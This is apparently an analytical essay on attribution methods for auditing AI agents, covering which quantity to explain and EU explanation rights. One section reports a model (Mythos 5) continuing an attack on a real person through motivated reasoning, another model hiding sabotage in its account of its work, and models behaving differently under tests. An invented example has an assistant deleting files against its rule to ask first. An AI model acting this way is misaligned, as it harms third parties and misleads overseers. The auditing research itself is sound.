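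The model may have attacked because it believed the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from shortly before a step in the attack. They started from the model's own summary of its work, which long-running agents use in place of their full history. In this summary, they first replaced misleading descriptions of the maintainer as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, that the internet connection was genuine, or that the attack was out of scope. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

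They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. They also asked the model directly, outside the task, whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was allowed. With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but the attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays.

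An auditor who explained the stated judgement would find that the clarifications had a large effect, and might recommend telling the agent more clearly who is real. An auditor who explained the attack rate would find no effect and conclude that this remedy doesn't work.

An explicit prohibition had a large effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. They added it on top of all 16 clarifications, so the result doesn't show what the prohibition would have done alone. The clarifications may have helped make it effective, in which case a Shapley attribution of the attack rate would give them some of the credit.

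A real effect can also go unnoticed when the rate is near 100%. If the clarifications had lowered the log-odds of attacking from 8 to 4, the rate would have fallen only from 99.97% to 98.2%, and there would still have been a nearly two-thirds chance that all 25 replays ended in an attack. It is therefore safe to conclude that the clarifications did not stop the attack, but not that they had no influence on the model.

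The model's answer to a direct question may not be a judgement it was using during the task. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in these replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so the question often raised something the model had not considered in writing. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 again after each step of an attack, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, but the evidence didn't support this change. A language model reviewed the 25 runs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, and evidence for a link in only 1.

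The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said it would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think training that rewards finishing tasks may be the cause, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

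An agent's account of its work can also differ from its reasoning. In an earlier AISI test, models continued sabotage they had apparently already begun. Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models.

### Which rate?

A rate depends on where the runs start and which actions count. These are three rates for Mythos 5:

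| Starting point | What counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The original exercise, from the beginning | Any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| A replay shortly before a step in the attack, with 16 clarifications | Continuing or preparing the attack | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| 100 simulated scenarios, after failed attempts at the task | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the others from Järviniemi and colleagues. The second measures whether Mythos 5 would stop an attack already under way, because that is where those replays begin. It does not estimate how often the model attacks people. Models that did not continue the attack typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, and the definition used in the replays still counts these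 runs as not attacking.

Two models can have the same rate for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in any of the 100 scenarios. When they stopped short, GPT-5.5's reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mainly about harm or the limits of the task. If that reasoning reflects what stopped them, GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attack once the obstacles were gone. The rates alone would give an auditor no reason to expect this.

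Recognising a test can also lower a rate. In only 2% of these runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less but raised this possibility far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often suspected that its surroundings were simulated.

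### What a rate costs

Measuring a rate precisely takes many runs. Three attacks in 25 replays are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. An auditor needs nearly 400 runs with a sentence and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the sentence raises a rate from 50% to 60%. If an action occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

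Dividing a rate among many features takes many more runs. Computing exact Shapley values for ten passages in a prompt requires a rate for each of the 1,024 combinations of passages, or 102,400 runs at 100 runs per combination. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires, and consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Removing a few suspected passages is more realistic for most audits.

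The auditor also needs an environment that can be reset to the same point. Real emails, customers and websites can't be reset, and repeating a harmful action on real systems would be unacceptable. A simulator avoids both problems, but the agent may notice that it is in a simulation.

Searching logs can show that an action is rare in them, but not how often an agent takes it when it has the opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity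 to do the same thing, so dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give the rate in situations that did. A log search also can't show what would have happened if a sentence had been removed from a run.

An auditor who has the logged history and the original model can cut the history just before the action, have the model write new reasoning and a new action 100 times, and count the results without carrying out any of the calls. This takes less work than replaying the run in a working environment, and it shows whether the action was typical or rare at that point. It doesn't catch cases where the agent holds back at this step and acts ten steps later, which is why the AISI replays ran for up to 50 turns.

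Without the original model, an auditor may have only the log. The auditor can still trace which visible text supports the action, but can't tell whether the agent would do it again.

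## How much of the disagreement comes from the attribution method?

So far we have mostly assumed that an attribution method divides credit for its target correctly. A sceptic could object that ensuring this is harder than choosing the target. If a method misrepresents what a model does, its maps for the logit, the value and the return will all be unreliable, and two of them may differ only because the method made different errors in each. On this view, an auditor should find a faithful method, one whose credits match the model's behaviour, before choosing a target.

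The delivery robot example shows that the attribution method can't cause all the disagreement. We know the robot's action values exactly, and three methods gave the same credits for each target, yet cargo's credit was 5 for the state value and 0 for the choice. But nobody knows the right credits for a trained network, and there is good evidence that methods often give wrong credits there or that people often misread the maps.

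### Claims about agents that rested on maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used attribution maps to explain game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 made claims about agents based on these maps, 46 claims in all. In 40 of the claims, researchers inferred something about what the agent had learned, for example that a racing agent recognised the time of day from the background colour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

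They then tested three claims of this kind on their own actor-critic agents, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the game itself instead of painting over pixels. The first claim was that the agent in Breakout had learned to aim at tunnels, because the map highlighted the gap in the bricks. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the highlighting grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right.

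This also casts some doubt on the earlier reading of the critic's Breakout map, where highlighting at the far left of the wall seemed to show that the agent planned to dig there. The highlighting may depend on the location as much as on the tunnel. But Atrey and colleagues measured whether the map followed the tunnel and didn't measure whether the ball did, so the agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

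The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where enemies seemed to light up on the map as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness was weak, and its sign differed from one enemy to the next. Moving the enemies closer barely changed their brightness.

The interpretation failed in both tests even though the target stayed the same, which supports the sceptic. The maps may have correctly shown which pixels change the network's output when altered. The mistake was to read "tunnel" or "nearby enemy" into those pixels.

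In the third test, Atrey and colleagues edited Amidar's score display, which was often as bright on the map as the player, in four ways, such as freezing it or making it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the display's brightness hardly changed, and the correlation between the two changes was only 0.04 to 0.27. They conclude that the agent's behaviour can't be determined from the maps. However, the maps explained the network's output on single frames, while the test measured reward over up to 1,000 steps. A feature can affect the output equally strongly in two situations but lead the agent to lose a life in only one of them. At least some of this disagreement could therefore come from the choice of output to explain rather than the attribution method.

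### What credits can't show about small changes

The sceptic can draw a more general argument from a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the same as before, except that the reference can be an average over many inputs. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

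Suppose an auditor sees only the credits and has to decide between two hypotheses about small changes to one feature, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The theorem states that no decision rule can guarantee better results than guessing across all the models in question. More precisely, take the rule's lowest probability of being right over the models where the first hypothesis holds, and its lowest over the models where the second holds. The two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem needs two assumptions:

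- The reference must lie at least partly outside the range of small changes.
- The class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose a robot's logit for braking depends on the size of an obstacle, which is 0 in the reference input and 2 now. In robot A, the logit stays at 0 up to size 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. In robot B, it rises from 0 to 2 by size 1 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both logits are 0 at the reference and 1 now, so every complete method gives the obstacle a credit of 1 in both robots. But a slightly larger obstacle would raise A's logit and lower B's. The plain gradient distinguishes the two, since it is +1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always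 detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, though it can fail badly for larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks, since a method could work well on those without a guarantee for all possible models. They used eight datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests involved single pixels, however, and an auditor would rarely need to know what one pixel does.

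*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, showing that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail. The paper therefore recommends assigning credit to groups of features instead.

The theorem applies to logit differences as well as logits, so choosing a better target doesn't avoid it. But it doesn't cover some of the questions that matter most in an audit, such as whether the robot would have waited without the pedestrian. That question is about a change all the way to the reference value, and a feature that is either present or absent can't change by a small amount. Bilodeau and colleagues trace the failure to a mismatch between completeness, which makes the credits add up to a difference from the reference, and questions about small changes. They advise defining the task first, then running the model on many altered inputs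 and reading the answer from the results. The auditor still has to decide which output to read.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Running a model on altered inputs helps only if the auditor knows what to alter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers with deliberate faults. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so a model estimating age learned to rely on the tag. They used a striped pattern and a blurred background the same way.

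When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it. The blur was much harder to detect. When the researchers explained ordinary images without the added signal, as someone unaware of the fault would, the maps could not conclusively separate faulty models from sound ones. Maps of sound models could also wrongly suggest that the model relied on the signal.

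In one study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Those not warned about possible faults could not detect them with any of the explanations. Those who were warned benefited only from a method that tests for a named concept, and only when the fault was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a different measure of success and argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown faults.

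No choice of target would help with an image that lacks the tag. When the tag is present, the target matters, and Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the attribution for the category that the tag indicates, here children before puberty. An auditor who explained another category's score might miss the tag even with a good method.

### Changing the target and the method separately

Varying either the output or the attribution method while holding the other fixed can change the explanation considerably. As described earlier, changing only the score used for a language model's token reordered the credits considerably when integrated gradients was the method throughout. Rosynski and colleagues compared several methods on game-playing agents. In Seaquest, Grad-CAM failed to show the oxygen gauge or the divers the player had collected, and its maps were often inverted. Guided backpropagation,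 which discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network, showed most of the important features.

Neither comparison shows which map was right. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) built a test with a known answer by training image classifiers to output a chosen category whenever a trigger pattern appeared in the picture. A good map of that category's score should highlight the trigger. They checked each map by replacing its highest-ranked pixels with those from the original picture, which had no trigger, and measuring how often the trigger still worked.

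Nine attribution methods were tested with both the logit and the probability as the target. Integrated gradients and related methods did better with logits, while Grad-CAM and a similar method did better with probabilities. For plain gradient methods, the better target varied. The differences were smaller on datasets with more categories, though the three datasets also differed in other ways.

Yang and colleagues also varied whether the test measured the change in logits or in probabilities. The methods' relative performance stayed consistent within each dataset, so the results depended on which output they explained but hardly on which one they measured afterwards.

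This consistency probably comes from the benchmark's design. The trigger controls the prediction almost completely, so it is the right explanation for both the logit and the probability, and when their maps disagree, at least one is wrong. The benchmark therefore measures how accurately each method explains each target. It doesn't test cases where two targets have different right explanations, as with the robot's cargo.

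In a more recent paper, *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compare targets and methods on the same tasks. They attribute a language model's output to its components rather than to parts of its input. They take two similar prompts that call for different answers, keep some components' activity from the first prompt, and replace the activity of the rest with their activity from the second. Their method learns to rank the components so that keeping only the top-ranked ones preserves the model's original answer as well as possible, however many are kept.

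Measuring "as well as possible" requires a number, which serves as the target. They tried the difference between the two answers' logits, the log-probability of the original answer (cross-entropy), and the logit difference mapped to a value between 0 and 1 (soft accuracy). They scored each ranking with two metrics. CPR is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains, averaged over increasing numbers of components. Compactness measures how often the original answer still beats the other one, giving more weight to small sets of components. The table shows averages over ten tasks.

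| Training objective | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Soft accuracy | 1.19 | 0.53 |

The ranking trained on logit differences has an advantage on the metric built on them, but not on the other metric. Almost half of its lead over cross-entropy comes from one task, where it scored 3.29. Without that task, the averages would be 1.48 for logit differences and 1.27 for cross-entropy.

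A higher CPR doesn't necessarily mean greater faithfulness. An exact copy of the full model would score about 1. A score of 1.67 means that the reduced model typically prefers the original answer by a wider margin than the full model does, so training on the logit difference partly rewards exaggerating that margin. Another objective, based on the KL divergence, scored 0.98, which was the lowest of these four but the closest to an exact copy's score. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so very high values for some sets can hide poor values for others. They introduced compactness partly for this reason.

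The results also depend on how a test intervenes. Arora and colleagues usually keep the top components and replace the rest. They also trained a version that replaces the top components and tries to switch the model to the other answer. Each version did better on the test that intervened in the same way.

The same experiments strongly support the sceptic. On four arithmetic tasks, with the logit difference as the target throughout, integrated gradients reached a compactness of 0.47 to 0.52. A simpler method, which multiplies each component's gradient by the change in its activity, reached 0.02, no better than a random ranking. Changing the method could therefore turn a useful ranking into a worthless one, while changing the objective moved average compactness by only 0.01. But all three objectives reward the same answer to the same prompt, so switching between them barely changes what is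 being explained. Replacing the advantage with the state value, or one contrast action with another, changes it much more.

### Matching the test to the target

These results suggest extending Nguyen's testing rule from language models to any agent. Under this rule, a test changes only the features that could receive credit, then measures the quantity that the attribution explained.

The correct credits for the robot's state value are +5 for cargo and −2 for the pedestrian. A matched test confirms both, since removing the cargo lowers the state value from 7 to 2 and removing the pedestrian raises it from 7 to 9. If the auditor instead measures the probability of waiting, removing the cargo leaves it at 0.73, while removing the pedestrian lowers it to 0.27. The cargo has the most credit but seems to do nothing, so the auditor would reject a correct attribution. The auditor would be right to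 reject it only as an explanation of why the robot waited. A similar mismatch may explain why the parts that contributed most to a reward model's score often had little effect when researchers swapped in activity from the rejected response.

Checking whether the credits add up can mislead in the same way. The credits in Nguyen's experiments often missed the correct total by a wide margin, so an auditor who required completeness would have rejected them. But Nguyen also tested the rankings directly. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked tokens one by one and measures how quickly the score falls, while the insertion test reveals them in the same order and measures how quickly it rises. The attribution's ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens on the deletion test and 78% on the insertion test.

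The size of the error in the total was also only weakly correlated with how much better a ranking did than random orders (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). This makes sense because a method can put the tokens in the right order and still get the total wrong. A method could also satisfy completeness by giving one arbitrary token all the credit.

These results show that the rankings are better than a random order, but not that they are accurate. It is also unclear how closely the tests followed Nguyen's own rule. He attributed each token's logit, but his framework lists the log-probability as the score for this type of explanation, and he doesn't specify which of the two the tests measured.

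Even a matched test can mislead if it produces inputs that the model would never receive in practice. Deleting tokens or greying out pixels may change the output because the input has become unusual, even if the removed part didn't matter. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by restoring pixels from the original picture, and Atrey and colleagues reduced it by moving objects within the game. An auditor of the delivery robot could do the same by testing it at a crossing with no pedestrian, instead of blanking out part of its camera image.

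## Which quantity should an auditor choose for a given safety question?

A matched test can confirm that cargo raises the delivery robot's state value, but it doesn't show whether the state value was worth explaining. There are four main views on what to explain: the agent's behaviour, its aims, the outcomes of its actions, or whichever quantity answers the auditor's question.

### Behaviour, aims, outcomes or the question

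An auditor might choose to explain behaviour because a forecast or a reward score harms nobody until an agent acts. Every agent also has some behaviour to explain, while a language-model agent in use may have no critic, and its developer may keep the reward model private. Anyone who can run the agent can check the explanation by changing a feature and watching what the agent does. But an explanation of what a robot did at one crossing may not hold at the next, and no auditor can test every crossing.

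Values and rewards may fill that gap, because an auditor who knows what an agent is trying to achieve can predict its behavior in situations nobody has tested. This works best for agents that choose actions by comparing estimated values. For other agents, a value map only suggests an aim, which the auditor still has to test. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran straight past the states its critic rated highest.

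Beechey and colleagues describe outcomes as "perhaps the most important and distinguishing aspect" of reinforcement learning agents. Unlike a classifier's output, an agent's action changes the situation it faces next, and the same action can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. An auditor with limited time might reasonably ignore features that only steer the agent between equally good routes. The outcome doesn't have to be the return, since their framework could also explain the next state or the immediate reward. However, explaining outcomes can make a reckless agent look as safe as a careful one if a backup happens to undo every mistake, because then no feature affects the result.

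The last view is that no quantity is best overall, so an auditor should write down the question and choose the quantity to fit it. Nguyen's practical reason is that different explanations support different repairs. Query-conditioned attribution already does this by taking the auditor's question as an input. This view is the most defensible of the four because each of the others is right for some questions, but it makes the audit depend on someone asking a good question.

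Research surveys don't settle which quantity an auditor should choose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by how they explain and by what they explain, which can be the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. These categories differ mainly in how much behaviour they cover, and none specifies the quantity to explain. For example, reward decomposition counts as a way of explaining an action, although it divides action values.

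Saulières notes that researchers disagree on how to classify these methods. An earlier survey by Puiutta and Veith separates explanations of single choices from explanations of whole policies. Another, by Dazeley and colleagues, puts methods that explain how an agent's perception affects its actions in the same category as methods that explain how it affects its outcomes, though Beechey and colleagues insist on separating the two. Two tools from the same category can therefore answer different questions.

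### What a why-question asks for

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known defence of starting from the question. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, summarises his view: an explanation answers a request for information, and context affects both which question arises and how good an answer is. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) tells of a guest who asks why a tower must have such a long shadow. The tower's height would normally explain the shadow, but by the end of the story it appears that the builder chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace, so the shadow explains the height.

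In this theory, a why-question has three parts: the fact to be explained, the alternatives to it, and the kind of reason that counts as relevant. "Why did the assistant delete the folder?" specifies only the fact. The questioner might be comparing deletion with archiving or with asking first, and might want to know the trigger, the expected benefit, or the incentive in training.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton considers a fire whose causes include oxygen and a spark. Normally only the spark explains the fire. The delivery robot's cargo is like the oxygen because it supports waiting and going equally.

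Tim Miller's 2019 review of how people explain things introduced many AI researchers to this work. His *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes a rule Lipton proposed in 1990, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. Subtracting one action's score from another's is a rough numerical version of this rule, because anything that supports both actions equally cancels out. Miller adds that the alternative people have in mind shows what they expected to happen, and therefore what they don't know. An auditor who is unsure which contrast action to use can ask the person who complained what the agent should have done.

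Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that contrasts don't matter in this way, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" The driving agent takes one action at a time, so "it braked and did not continue" and "it braked and did not change lanes" describe the same event. Temple's reading would miss that the pedestrian explains why the agent braked rather than continued, while the car in the next lane explains why it braked rather than changed lanes.

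Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more serious objection in 1987, arguing that van Fraassen puts so few limits on what counts as relevant that almost anything can explain almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* suggest part of a reply. An explanation may seem to depend on context only because someone has left a detail such as the contrast unstated, and stating it can remove the dependence. Once an auditor has named the quantity, the contrast action, the reference input and the rule for dividing credit, the correct credits no longer depend on anyone's interests, although the auditor may still have asked the wrong question about the risk.

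### Five questions and their quantities

The table matches five common safety questions to quantities. It assumes that the attribution has passed a test matched to its target.

| Safety question | Quantity to explain | What "no influence" rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered this action? | The action's margin over a named alternative, or its log-odds | The feature tipped this choice against that alternative | It acted through the agent's earlier words, another passage repeated it, or it matters against a different alternative |
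| What did the agent expect? | The value estimate, if possible divided by event or time | The feature changed the forecast | It decided the action |
| What did the action cause? | The return, or a direct measure of one harm | The agent's use of the feature changed the average result in the tested environment | It decided the action, caused a harm nobody measured, or matters elsewhere |
| What did training reward? | The reward margin between the response and a plausible rival | The feature separated these two scores | The policy has the habit anyway, or the feature matters for other pairs |
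| Would it happen again? | The rate over fresh runs from a stated starting point | The feature has a large effect on the rate | It has a small effect, shaped the logged run, or matters from other starting points |

Answering a question about an action's consequences takes two steps. To find out what the action caused, the auditor returns to the same state, substitutes another action and compares the results. To find out which information was responsible, the auditor hides a feature and lets the agent choose again.

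None of these quantities reveals how the agent reached its decision. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't show causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, but that people can easily read both into them.

A finding that a feature had no influence is reassuring if the feature is an applicant's ethnicity, but worrying if it is a safety rule.

### An assistant deletes a folder

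Suppose a user asks an email assistant to tidy up old projects. The mailbox displays a warning that storage is nearly full, and a colleague has written that the Harbour project is closed. The assistant's instructions include a rule to ask before deleting anything, but it deletes the Harbour folder without asking or looking inside. The folder held the only signed copies of several contracts.

Let w, e and r stand for the warning, the colleague's email and the rule, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. In this invented case, the logits are

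- deleting: 3w + 2e
- archiving: 2 + 2e
- asking: 3 + r

With all three features present, the assistant has a 58% probability of deleting the folder, 21% of archiving it and 21% of asking. Suppose also that its critic predicts a user rating of 6 − w + e, and that the reward model's margin for deleting over asking is −1 + 2w. Each credit in percentage points in the table is the change in the result when that feature is added to the other two. The other credits are the same whether they are computed with gradients, integrated gradients or Shapley values.

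| Explained quantity | Storage warning | Colleague's email | Rule to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of deleting minus archiving | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of deleting minus asking | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Forecast of the user's rating | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Chance of losing the contracts, with a full backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of losing the contracts, without a backup | +51 points | +33 points | −9 points |
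| Reward margin of deleting over asking | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of fresh runs with a deletion | +25 points | +9 points | −2 points |

The storage warning was the main trigger for deletion, whichever alternative the auditor compares it with. The colleague's email raised the logits of archiving and deleting by the same amount, so an auditor who compares only those two would dismiss it. But the email also made the assistant more likely to delete the folder rather than ask, which matters for security because anyone who can email the user could write something similar.

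The forecast would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what triggered the assistant's action. The warning lowers the forecast, perhaps because people with full mailboxes tend to give low ratings, so the warning seems to count against the action. The forecast would help an auditor who wanted to know which users the assistant predicts it will satisfy.

In this mailbox, no feature affects whether the contracts survive, because there is a full backup. But the assistant would behave the same way in a mailbox without a backup, where the warning raises the chance of losing the contracts from 6% to 58%.

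The reward model favours deletion by the same margin whether or not the rule is present, so further training against it would not teach the assistant to follow the rule. The developers would need to correct the reward model or add a separate check, and they could not have learned this from an explanation of the action alone.

The last row comes from an imagined test with 400 fresh runs for each condition. The assistant deletes a folder in 31% of runs with the rule and 33% without it. Allowing for chance, the rule might prevent as many as 8 deletions in every 100 runs, or none at all. The test is too small to show whether the rule has any effect, but it does show that the rule isn't an adequate safeguard.

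The contracts receive no credit in any row of the table, although they are the reason the deletion mattered. An attribution divides credit only among the things an agent observed. The assistant never opened the folder, so the contracts could not have influenced its choice. To find the assistant's failure to check the folder, the auditor would have to ask why it deleted the folder rather than looking inside.

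Some actions may have no contrastive explanation. Without the storage warning, the assistant would delete the folder 6% of the time and archive it 47% of the time. Suppose it deletes the folder in one such run. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a probabilistic hypothesis can't explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. On this view, the assistant's policy can't explain why it deleted the folder rather than archiving it, so the auditor can only explain why deletion had a 6% chance and judge whether that is too high.

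### Choosing the target after seeing the results

Every row of the table is correct, so a developer could publish only a reassuring row without stating anything false. For example, "Nothing in the mailbox affected whether files were lost" is true with the backup, and "The colleague's email did not affect the choice between deleting and archiving" is also true. This makes Kitcher and Salmon's objection a practical problem, because a developer who can choose the question after seeing the answers can probably find a harmless explanation.

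The risk grows with the number of choices. If each analysis has a 20% chance of missing a real trigger and a developer runs six independent analyses, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Analyses of the same agent are rarely independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but the developer can also vary the method, the reference input and the contrast action, which gives them more analyses to choose from.

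Honest researchers can also fit an explanation to results they have already seen. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 study accidentally swapped the credits for the taxi's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The study interpreted the swapped credits, and the researchers later corrected that interpretation.

Naming the quantity to explain before running any attribution removes much of this freedom. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts. An auditor would need to record the safety question, the quantity to explain, the contrast action, the reference input, the method, and the size of effect that would count as a problem. Nguyen's five choices cover much of this list for language models.

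An auditor can automate some of these choices with fixed rules. Liu and colleagues use templates and simple keyword matching to build the contrast action from the auditor's question and the logged action. The rules don't use the labelled source, so nobody can adjust the contrast to suit the answer. But the templates cover only four kinds of question, and each new kind needs another template.

Naming a target in advance has limits. A developer could run every analysis privately and then name the target with the most flattering result, so someone outside the company should choose it. Auditors can't foresee every incident, but they can write down the question after one occurs and before computing any credits. If the target never changes, developers may adjust their systems until that one map looks good. A single target can also miss unexpected problems, such as the programming errors that Rosynski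 and colleagues found only because they had mapped the value stream as well as the advantage stream.

Reporting several quantities helps with the last two problems, but makes false alarms more likely. With six quantities and 20 features, an auditor has 120 credits to examine. If harmless features look suspicious by chance 5% of the time, the auditor would get about six false alarms. Averaging the quantities wouldn't help, because a logit, a user rating and a chance of losing files have different units and measure different things.

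A sensible compromise is to base the main finding on one quantity named in advance, and to report results for a short, fixed list of others regardless of how they turn out. For the email assistant, the main quantity could be the margin of deleting over asking, because the rule required it to ask. The list could include the margin over archiving, the chance of losing files without a backup, and the rate over fresh runs. The auditor could explore other quantities but should label those results as exploratory and test them on new cases.

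### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't name a quantity to explain, though legislators could also settle the choice that way. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page with the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except those in point 2. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

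The organisation using the system then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining only a value estimate would probably not be enough, because that explains a forecast and not the decision. An attribution of the system's output might help explain the main elements, but it wouldn't show what part the output played if a person made the final decision. The article probably doesn't cover the email assistant, because Annex III does not list ordinary email management.

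*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for a demanding interpretation in which explanations cover the system's purpose, the specific data used, and how that data led to a particular outcome. BEUC wants people to be able to recognise and challenge violations of their rights. This is a policy position, and the article it interprets contains no such list.

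The right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act formally applies already. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the AI Omnibus, this year's amending law, left that date unchanged. The amendment also did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, those rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The right may therefore have little practical effect until then, although the Commission or a court could read the two dates differently. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August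 2030 even if their designs do not change.

Another part of the amendment may matter more to auditors of agents. It has the Commission's AI Office supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An email assistant could be one of these systems. The Office can order companies to provide access to the systems and explanations relating to them, and to keep relevant data and documents. The law doesn't specify what an explanation must cover, so the Office could name the quantity, the contrast action and the test in its order, before the company computes any credits.
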